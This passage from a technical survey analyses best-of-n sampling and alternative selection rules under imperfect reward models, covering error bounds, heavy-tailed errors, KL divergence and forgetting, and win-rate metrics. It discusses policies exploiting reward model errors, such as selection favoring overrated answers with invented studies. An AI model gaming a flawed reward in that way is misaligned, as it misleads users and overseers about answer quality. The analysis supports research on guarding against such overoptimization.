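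Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on small proxy reward models trained on a larger reward model's preferences, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak in gold reward when there was one. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the base model was the best choice. In a more artificial test, where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 percent of scores, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 percent more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

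*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this kind of calibration to several scoring models at once. Its method uses a small set of gold-scored samples to tune each model's weight, which can become negative if the model's scores tend to be higher for worse responses. Extra models help most when their errors are independent. In an example with normally distributed scores, accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of independent models grows, but levels off sooner if their errors are correlated.

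When people provide the gold scores, a developer may be able to afford only a few. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* uses repeated human ratings of a small set of items to forecast how human-rated quality will change. At a small KL divergence D, it approximates the gain by A√D + B·D, where A measures how well the proxy agrees with the ratings and B indicates whether the gain accelerates or levels off. Forecasts using both terms were more accurate than those using A alone. But the tests stopped at 0.10 nats, about half the divergence of best-of-2, so they don't show that the method could locate a peak at n = 7.

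### Is there a better rule for imperfect rewards?

Tuning n limits the harm from reward model errors, but another selection rule might use the same flawed scores better. Two papers that share an author, Adam Block, reach opposite conclusions about this.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures success by average gold reward. It measures the proxy's quality by its mean squared error ε², the average squared difference between proxy and gold reward over the base model's answers. It then examines how far a selection rule falls short of some better policy π*, given ε².

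By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on a policy's answers is at most √(C · ε²). Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and C is the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, averaged over the policy's answers. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. If ε is 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most about 0.10 for best-of-8. For best-of-1,000 the bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 on this scale.

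Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C · ε²), where C now belongs to π*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from constants and logarithms, their bound for best-of-n is

C/n + √(n · ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as π*'s. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. At the best n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) when C is fixed, compared with ε for the best possible rule. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would therefore make best-of-n's guaranteed shortfall only about 100 times smaller. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so a better proof could not close the gap.

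The problem arises when π* occasionally gives a very rare answer. Suppose it copies the base model 99 percent of the time and otherwise returns an answer from the base model's top 0.01 percent. Its C is only 2. Best-of-n needs about 100 draws to return those top answers as often as π* does, which makes its C about 50 and its bound on the average error five times that of π*.

To avoid this, Huang and colleagues maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C − 1)/2. In the resulting policy, the density ratio is

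(proxy reward − λ)/β

for answers with proxy rewards above λ and zero for the rest, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas an exponential tilt's grows exponentially and can give far more weight to extreme scores. With a suitable β, this chi-squared rule matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The exponential tilt can fail to do so at any β.

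Their algorithm estimates λ from a batch of samples and then uses rejection sampling. With more draws, it follows the intended policy more closely, but the selection doesn't become stronger. *Sample, Don't Search* similarly contrasts its own sampler, which approaches a fixed exponential tilt, with best-of-n, which moves further from the base model as n increases. The chi-squared rule needs on the order of 1/ε draws, somewhat more than best-of-n at its best n. The ideal β depends on two quantities that a developer usually doesn't know.

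Sriraman and Block argued in March 2026 that best-of-n looks suboptimal only because of how Huang and colleagues measure success and error. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by gold win rate. Their measure of error, ε_pw, is the share of random pairs of base answers that the proxy orders wrongly. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied under either the proxy or the gold reward but not both.

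If a policy's density ratio to the base model never exceeds M, the proxy misranks pairs of one policy answer and one base answer at most M times as often as it misranks pairs of base answers. Best-of-n's ratio never exceeds n, so its proxy and gold win rates differ by at most n · ε_pw, where ε_pw is the error rate on pairs of base answers. In the invented studies, ε_pw is 0.039, so the win rates could differ by up to 28 percentage points at n = 7, but they actually differ by 11.

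Rare answers matter much less for win rate than for average reward. Sriraman and Block describe π* by its *excess mass*, the probability it gives to answers beyond M times what the base model gives them. For the policy that sometimes returns a top ten-thousandth answer, the excess mass at M = 2 is 1 percent. Capping its density ratio at 2 would lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, even though those answers might provide most of its average reward.

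Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than the minimum, over all M, of

M · ε_pw + excess mass at M.

With the right n, best-of-n achieves this up to a constant and a factor of log(1/ε_pw). It is also close to optimal in computation, because even with a perfect reward model, any rule needs on the order of M draws to compete with a policy whose density ratios reach M.

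### Where the two results part

The two results are compatible because a small squared error does not imply a small pairwise error, or vice versa. Doubling every proxy score leaves all comparisons correct but can make the squared error large. If most answers have nearly the same gold reward, tiny random errors barely affect the squared error but scramble the order of those answers. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average gold reward, since a few misranked answers may account for most of the reward.

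When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate coincide, and both papers find best-of-n close to optimal. The ideal policy returns a random correct answer. If a fraction p of the base model's answers are correct, every answer this policy returns has a density ratio of 1/p, so the policy does not rely on a few especially rare answers.

This also explains the modest differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which scored answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions as right or wrong. They compared best-of-8,192 with the chi-squared rule at its best β, using four reward models and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6 percent, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the chi-squared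 rule raised it by 12.4 percent. The chi-squared rule had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations, but many differences were not statistically significant. Fixing n at 8,192 put best-of-n at a disadvantage. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better or needed fewer samples.

Sriraman and Block's assumptions suit rewards learned from comparisons, while Huang and colleagues' suit rewards in real units, such as money. Both sets of guarantees are weak for ordinary reward models. The reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used disagreed with 29 percent of human judgments, partly because people disagree with each other. If ε_pw were 29 percent, the bound n · ε_pw would exceed 100 percent once n reached 4.

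### Picking at random from the top fraction

Even if a well-chosen n is close to optimal, too large an n still does harm. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing n answers and returning one at random from the top 1/M. With 100 draws and M = 5, the rule picks one of the 20 highest-scoring answers. As n grows, the rule approaches threshold sampling with a separate threshold for each prompt.

The rule's proxy win rate approaches 1 − 1/(2M), and in the limit no answer is more than M times as likely as under the base model. The proxy and gold win rates therefore differ by at most M · ε_pw plus a finite-sampling error that shrinks as n grows, so additional draws no longer increase the exposure to reward errors.

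At high win rates, this rule has about 0.3 nats more KL divergence than best-of-n with the same proxy win rate, so it is clearly below the frontier. But being close to the frontier does not protect a rule against errors at the top of the ranking. The table shows the results of four rules, each with a proxy win rate of 90 percent, in the example of the invented studies.

| Rule | Average density ratio | Highest density ratio | Answers with invented studies | Gold win rate |
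|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt of the quantile | 5.0 | 10.0 | 18.1% | 73.9% |
| Best-of-9 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 16.6% | 75.4% |
| Chi-squared rule on the quantile | 4.4 | 6.7 | 12.9% | 79.1% |
| Random choice from the top fifth | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0% | 82.0% |

The exponential tilt has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with this proxy win rate, but the worst gold win rate in the table. It keeps its KL divergence low by favoring the highest scores, which here go to the answers with invented studies. The chi-squared rule has the lowest possible average density ratio, and choosing from the top fifth has the lowest possible maximum density ratio. The maximum matters most when the reward model badly overrates a small group of answers at the very top.

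Choosing from the top fifth also beats best-of-n at its best n, which reached 76.3 percent. Some top fraction always does at least as well as any best-of-n, whatever the pattern of errors. Given the score of the second-best of the n draws, the best draw is a random answer from all those the base model could give with a higher score. Best-of-n is therefore a random choice from a top fraction whose size depends on chance. Its gold win rate is an average of the win rates of these fractions, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The same argument applies to average gold reward, and to any rule whose density ratio depends only on the proxy quantile and rises with it.

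A developer has to know which fraction to use to benefit from this, and M needs tuning just as n does. The advantage also depends on where the errors lie. With the evenly spread normal errors from the start of this section, best-of-9 has a gold win rate of about 79 percent and the top fifth about 78 percent. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when developers don't need protection against choosing too large an n.

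The guarantees also cover comparisons with an opponent other than the base model, such as a stronger language model. If no answer is more than L times as likely under the opponent as under the base model, the bound on the damage from reward errors grows by a factor of L. For long answers from a much stronger model, L could be enormous.

### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

The best rule may vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the distribution of proxy scores to decide how cautious to be. It rescales scores so that the maximum is 1 and models the share of answers within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ), with a separate κ for each prompt. The share of answers within 0.01 of the maximum is 10 percent when κ is 2 and one in 10,000 when κ is 0.5.

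When many answers score near the maximum, selecting the highest scores adds little reward and may mostly exploit the reward model's errors, so the method moves towards the chi-squared rule. When high scores are rare, it moves towards an exponential tilt, which is better at picking them out. It estimates κ from the highest-scoring samples, typically the top 32 of 1,024.

In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-n's gold reward often fell at large n, while the chi-squared rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided best-of-n's decline and reached higher gold rewards than the chi-squared rule. Hsu and colleagues caution that estimates of κ are noisy with fewer than 50 draws and that their formula for converting κ into a selection rule is a heuristic. Their theory compares upper bounds on each rule's shortfall, so it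 doesn't prove which rule does better.

The method assumes that the spread of proxy scores is related to their errors, but a reward model can be wrong whatever the distribution of its scores. The method also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer converted them to quantiles, κ would be 1 for every prompt and the method would no longer adapt.

### Can extreme errors defeat selection by rank?

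Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed when many scores lie near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for distributions with rare but enormous values. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's gold reward may be no better than the base model's, even with a KL penalty.

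Best-of-n cannot produce such a policy, because it uses only the ranking of the scores and never makes an answer more than n times as likely as under the base model. Training on reward quantiles with a KL penalty would also rule out such a policy, since no quantile exceeds 1. But heavy-tailed errors can still make the ranking wrong.

Kwa and colleagues consider all answers whose proxy score is above a high cut-off. They assume that the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of these answers returns to the base model's average as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, their average quality grows without limit.

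For example, suppose half of the answers are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Among the top 63 percent of answers by proxy score, 80 percent are good. This share falls to 69 percent among the top 18 percent, 55 percent among the top 1 percent, and 50.5 percent among the top 0.01 percent. An extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, which is about as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. With exponentially distributed errors, the share of good answers would level off at 73 percent, and with normal errors it would approach 100 percent.

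This result does apply to best-of-n, because the answer it selects is a random draw from the base model's answers that score higher than the second-best sample, and that sample's score tends to rise with n. Under Kwa and colleagues' assumptions about heavy-tailed errors, the average quality of best-of-n's answers therefore eventually returns to that of the base model as n grows.

The reward models they tested mostly appeared light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. They also assume that errors are independent of quality, which is probably wrong in practice, as they acknowledge. Independent errors can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. The gold reward can fall below the base model's, as in the example of the invented studies, only if the reward model overrates answers that are worse than average.

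## What do KL divergence and win rate leave out?

Best-of-n is nearly optimal when policies are judged only by their KL divergence from the base model and their win rate against it. But KL divergence is a rough measure of the abilities a model loses, and it doesn't include the computation needed to draw n samples. Win rate against the base model doesn't measure how a policy would do against a stronger opponent, or how good the best of several of its answers would be. If either measure is replaced, the best policy can be quite different from best-of-n.

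### Does KL divergence predict lost abilities?

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by making the model worse at old ones.

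For a cleaner test, they trained a small network to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. A curve based on KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58 percent for the best measure of change in the network's weights. In the language model runs, KL divergence explained 71 percent. To manipulate the divergence directly, they computed the fully correct digit labels that were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that KL divergence matters more than the choice of algorithm, at least in the small network.

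A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27 percent of the variation. In one case, training a small Qwen model on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 14.0 percentage points. Training it on a larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 but lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points.

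*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes models learning new facts from documents. Across eight combinations of model, data set and test, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation was computed from six runs, too few to distinguish any of them from zero. A KL penalty was also unreliable in these experiments. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on hard mathematics fell from 37 to 24 percent without the penalty, but only to 36 percent with it. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50 to 24 percent without the penalty, and still fell to 28 percent with the same penalty.

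A KL penalty may work better when combined with other methods. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports almost no forgetting when training combined a KL penalty with replay, which mixes in data similar to the model's earlier training data.

Other measures of how far the outputs move have the same weakness. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model's outputs almost equally far, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, but the model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance with one method and 95 percent with the other. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that part of the difference lies inside the network, where supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the circuits behind old skills than reinforcement learning did.

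Unlike the methods in all these experiments, best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can get the original model back by switching it off, for some prompts or for all of them. The link between drift and forgetting therefore matters mostly for models trained to imitate best-of-n. When best-of-n itself makes answers worse in some respect, it is because answers with that flaw tend to score higher.

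### Equal divergence, different behavior

Gui and colleagues warn that policies with the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. Suppose 1 percent of a base model's answers contain insults. Best-of-8 can return an insulting answer only if at least one of its eight draws is insulting, so it gives insulting answers at most 7.7 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.20 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could give insulting answers 41 percent of the time, if it kept the base model's relative probabilities among insulting answers and among all other answers. KL divergence is an average over all answers, so limiting it still allows a large change in one kind of answer.

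Gui and colleagues add that training that penalizes an estimate of KL divergence may exploit errors in the estimate, keeping it low while the policy drifts from the original model. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't use an estimate of its divergence.

### The best policy under other measures of drift

The optimal policy changes if we measure drift differently. We again write g(u) for the density of reward quantiles among a policy's answers, and assume continuous rewards.

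Suppose the density ratio is capped at M, so that no answer may become more than M times as likely as under the base model. Threshold sampling that accepts the top 1/M of answers then has the highest win rate, 1 − 1/(2M), for the same reason it is optimal for a given average number of draws. Best-of-2 at most doubles any answer's probability and wins 66.7 percent of comparisons, while threshold sampling with the same cap wins 75 percent.

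With a pass-or-fail reward, threshold sampling draws answers until one passes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this also gives the lowest KL divergence of any policy that always passes.

**Chi-squared divergence.** This is the average of (g(u) − 1)² under the base model. (Huang and colleagues use half of it, which makes no difference to the optimum.) A policy's gain in win rate is

W − 1/2 = ∫ (u − 1/2)(g(u) − 1) du, integrating from 0 to 1.

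By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ²/12), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The two sides are equal only if g(u) − 1 is a multiple of u − 1/2. Best-of-2 meets this condition because g(u) = 2u, so g(u) − 1 = 2(u − 1/2). Its chi-squared divergence is 1/3, so the bound is √(1/36) = 1/6, which equals its gain. Best-of-2 is therefore optimal under chi-squared divergence, although it falls furthest short under KL divergence. Any random mixture of best-of-2 and the base model is also optimal, at a smaller chi-squared divergence.

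For larger budgets, the optimum discards every answer below some quantile and applies best-of-2 to the rest, because a straight line through these points would make g negative for the worst answers. With the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-8, the optimum keeps the top 31 percent of answers and wins 89.6 percent of comparisons, while best-of-8 wins 88.9 percent.

**Forward KL divergence.** The divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive runs in the opposite direction from the one in the best-of-n result. It takes the logarithm of the base model's probability divided by the policy's, and averages over the base model's answers. Researchers call it the *forward* KL divergence. For best-of-n it is

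n − 1 − log n,

which grows almost in proportion to n rather than to log n. It is 4.92 nats for best-of-8. The exponential tilt with the same ordinary KL divergence has a forward divergence of only 2.32 nats, although the two policies' win rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. They differ in how often they give bad answers. Best-of-8 returns an answer from the worst quarter about once in 65,000 tries, and the tilt does so about once in 1,000. Forward KL divergence penalizes a policy heavily for almost never giving answers that the base model gives often.

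The optimal density for forward KL divergence is 1/(a − cu), with a = c/(1 − exp(−c)). Its win rate and forward divergence are the same functions, W(c) and D(c), as the exponential tilt's win rate and reverse divergence. The frontier is therefore the same curve in both directions, but best-of-n is close to it only when the divergence is reverse KL.

| Measure of drift | Highest win rate at best-of-2's drift | Highest win rate at best-of-8's drift |
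|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 67.6% | 89.0% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 66.7% | 89.6% |
| Highest density ratio | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Forward KL divergence | 71.9% | 99.7% |
| *Best-of-n's own win rate* | *66.7%* | *88.9%* |

The 99.7 percent in the table can't be reached in practice, because that policy would have an ordinary KL divergence of about 180 nats. A large forward divergence is also harmless if it comes only from removing bad answers. In the small network, the ordinary KL divergence explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting, nearly as much as the forward one. The forgetting experiments therefore give little reason to prefer a policy that keeps more bad answers. But they also don't show that the ordinary KL divergence, the only direction in which best-of-n is nearly optimal, is the one that matters.

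### How much drift can sampling afford?

KL divergence and win rate don't measure the computation needed to reach the frontier. Best-of-n needs about exp(D + 1) draws per prompt to reach a KL divergence of D nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws per prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 30 | 29 trillion |

Trained models can move much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model, and that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 30 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence is 5 nats, which best-of-n would need 400 draws to reach.

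Chen and colleagues report even larger divergences, up to 70.6 for reinforcement learning and 1,254.7 for supervised fine-tuning, but these are forward KL divergences, so we can't put them into exp(D + 1). A comparison of sampling with training has to use the same direction for both. If the figures are in nats per answer, best-of-76 has about the same forward divergence as the first and best-of-1,263 about the same as the second.

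A higher win rate would rarely be reason enough to go beyond a KL divergence of 6 nats. If rewards have no ties, best-of-1,000 already wins 99.9 percent of comparisons with the base model at 5.9 nats. Going further makes sense mainly when the base model almost never gives a good answer, or when differences among its very best answers matter.

KL divergence does not measure how hard it is to find the right answers. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and one answer in a million passes. Because the reward has only two levels, best-of-n is exactly on the frontier at every n. But best-of-1,000 succeeds only about 0.1 percent of the time, and at any practical n, best-of-n stays near the bottom of the curve. A policy that succeeds half the time needs a divergence of only 6.2 nats, but best-of-n takes about 690,000 draws per prompt to reach that success rate.

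Reinforcement learning has the same problem at first, because it also learns from the model's own samples, but each round of training can build on the last. Sessa and colleagues train the model to imitate its own best-of-n samples, then repeat the process. If each round imitated best-of-8 perfectly, seven rounds would be equivalent to best-of-2,097,152 from the original model. This requires a reward that separates better answers from worse ones in each round. With the pass-or-fail reward, eight draws would almost never include a success to learn from, unless training on easier prompts had already helped with the hard one.

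Matrenok and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning that uncovers rare successful behavior from *sharpening*, which concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. They cite studies in which sharpening accounts for most of the gains. Where that is true, training's ability to find rare behavior matters less, because a moderate number of draws is enough for best-of-n to find the solutions that sharpening favors.

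### Cheaper ways to sample

Threshold sampling needs fewer draws on average than best-of-n because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough answer. For a win rate of 90 percent, it stops after one draw 20 percent of the time and needs more than nine only 13 percent of the time, while best-of-9 always makes nine. Matching best-of-n's win rate takes (n + 1)/2 draws on average. This saving requires knowing the right threshold for each prompt, which takes samples to estimate.

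Threshold sampling may not be faster than best-of-9 even when it uses fewer draws, because it has to score each answer before deciding whether to draw another, while a developer can run best-of-9's draws at the same time. Drawing in batches shortens the wait but gives up some of the saving in draws.

Choosing among partial answers, as in the block-by-block method of Mudgal and colleagues, can reach a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n with the same amount of sampling. Beirami and colleagues estimate that such methods generally achieve a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many draws. Each choice among six continuations can add as much as log 6 − 5/6 = 0.96 nats, so an answer of eight blocks can reach up to 7.7 nats while generating about as much text as six full answers. Best-of-n would need almost 6,000 draws to reach the same divergence. Whether the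 added divergence is useful depends on how well the network that scores the blocks judges unfinished answers.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n takes more compute at the start than sampling with best-of-n, but less per answer. A model that imitates best-of-8 generates one answer per prompt instead of eight. If training it took as much compute as generating 10 million answers, it would save that much after about 1.4 million prompts. A developer with fewer prompts, or one who often changes the reward, may do better with best-of-n even if the imitation is perfect.

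### Wins against a stronger opponent

Win rate against the base model saturates. Best-of-100 beats the base model 99.01 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 beats it 99.99 percent of the time. But best-of-10,000 beats best-of-100 in 99 percent of direct comparisons, because the argument that gave n/(n + 1) also shows that best-of-a beats best-of-b with probability a/(a + b). A stronger opponent is therefore a much more informative test for a system that already beats its base model almost every time.

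A stronger opponent also changes which policy is optimal. If the opponent is best-of-8, an answer with quantile u beats it only when all eight of the opponent's draws score lower, which happens with probability u⁸. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is then an exponential tilt by u⁸ instead of u.

| Policy with a KL divergence of 1.20 nats | Win rate against the base model | Win rate against best-of-8 |
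|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| Tilt by u⁸ | 83.9% | 58.0% |

The tilt by u⁸ beats the base model less often than best-of-8 does, but it beats best-of-8 more than half the time. An answer of median quality has almost no chance against best-of-8, so the tilt uses little of its divergence to avoid mediocre answers and concentrates probability on the very best ones. Best-of-8 falls 8 percentage points short of the best possible win rate against itself, but less than 0.1 points short against the base model.

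Many published evaluations compare a model's answers with human-written answers or those of a strong language model. Sriraman and Block give the example of AlpacaEval, an automated comparison against a model such as GPT-4. The near-optimality result does not guarantee that best-of-n is nearly optimal in such a test.

### When users draw several answers

Programmers often ask a model for several solutions and keep one that works. The quality of a single answer then matters less than the quality of the best among k answers. Matrenok and colleagues derived the policy that maximizes this, minus β times the KL divergence of a single answer. When the reward is the quantile u, the optimal density satisfies

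g(u) = C + G(u)ᵏ/β,

where G(u) is the share of the policy's own answers with quantiles below u, and C is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. An answer's density ratio therefore depends on the probability that it would beat k of the policy's other answers. For k = 1, the solution is the usual exponential tilt.

The expected quantile of the best of the k answers is 1 − β(1 − C), which is also the chance that this answer beats a single answer from the base model. The next table compares, for a user who draws four answers, policies with the same KL divergence as best-of-8.

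| Policy with a KL divergence of 1.20 nats | Win rate of one answer | Win rate of the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| Optimal for one answer | 89.0% | 97.2% |
| Optimal for the best of four | 81.5% | 98.7% |

The policy designed for four draws loses less than half as many comparisons as best-of-8, although its individual answers are worse on average. It still gives poor answers about 30 percent as often as the base model does, because the user will discard most of them. Allowing these poor answers leaves more KL divergence for making the very best answers more likely. They become up to 54 times as likely as under the base model, compared with at most eight times for best-of-8.

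This comparison counts the KL divergence of each answer the policy writes. If only the answer the user keeps matters, taking the best of four best-of-8 answers is the same as best-of-32, which is also nearly optimal for its KL divergence of 2.50 nats. Counting every answer is more natural if the concern is how training changes a model, and counting only the kept answer is more natural if the concern is what the user finally sees.

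Matrenok and colleagues show that, with a pass-or-fail reward, drawing k answers has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the reward by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is that policy's success rate on the prompt. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 on a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.004 on an easy one with p = 0.9. Four draws on the easy prompt almost always include a success, so there is little reason to move the policy further from the original model there. In experiments on mathematics and programming, the researchers used this adjustment to control how much ordinary training methods sharpened a model.

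### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that some form of win rate is the only sensible measure if comparisons between answers are all we have. They require two things of any measure of a model's quality. If there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each give one fixed answer, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. If the model, the opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture, the score must be the average of the scores for each component, weighted by its share of the mixture.

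The proof starts from the fact that any evaluation is a mixture of cases, each with one prompt and one answer on each side. The first demand implies that each case contributes h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the model's answer and h is some increasing function. The second implies that the total is the average of h(p). Ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p.

The argument does not determine which h to use. If the Bradley–Terry formula is correct and h is the log odds, the measure is average reward minus the opponent's average reward. So expected reward is also acceptable under the proof, given the assumption that people most often use to justify it. Under ordinary win rate, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 counts eleven times as much as raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, but under the log odds the second improvement counts almost six times as much as the first.

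However, in the setting where best-of-n is nearly optimal, the better answer always wins, so p is either 0 or 1. Any h that is finite at both values then ranks policies in the same order as ordinary win rate, and the choice of h matters only when people disagree about which answer is better.

Disagreement among people also weakens the complaint that win rate ignores margins. If people prefer one answer only 55 percent of the time, it counts as 0.55 of a win, not a whole one. Zhang and Ranganath calculate the win rate from drawing two base answers and keeping the one a person prefers. It is 1/2 + 2V, where V is the variance, across the base model's answers, of the chance that people prefer an answer to a random other one. If everyone always agrees, V is 1/12 and the win rate is 66.7 percent, the same as for best-of-2. If those chances are spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent, the win rate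 is only 50.7 percent, which reflects how little the choice matters. A reward model used as a judge usually counts the higher-scoring answer as a full win, however small its lead, and this removes the information about margins.

We also have to choose which opponent to measure win rate against. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same policy has the highest win rate against every opponent. But that policy always gives the best answer, however much KL divergence that requires. When we limit KL divergence, the best policy depends on the opponent, as the best-of-8 example shows.

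Their second demand also rules out scoring a model by whether at least one of several answers suits the user. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely interpretations, and a user draws two answers and keeps the one that fits. A model that always answers the first interpretation satisfies this user half the time, and so does a model that always answers the second. A model that picks one of the two at random for each answer succeeds 75 percent of the time, but under the second demand it would still score 50 percent. Win rate is therefore easiest to defend when people use each answer on its own.
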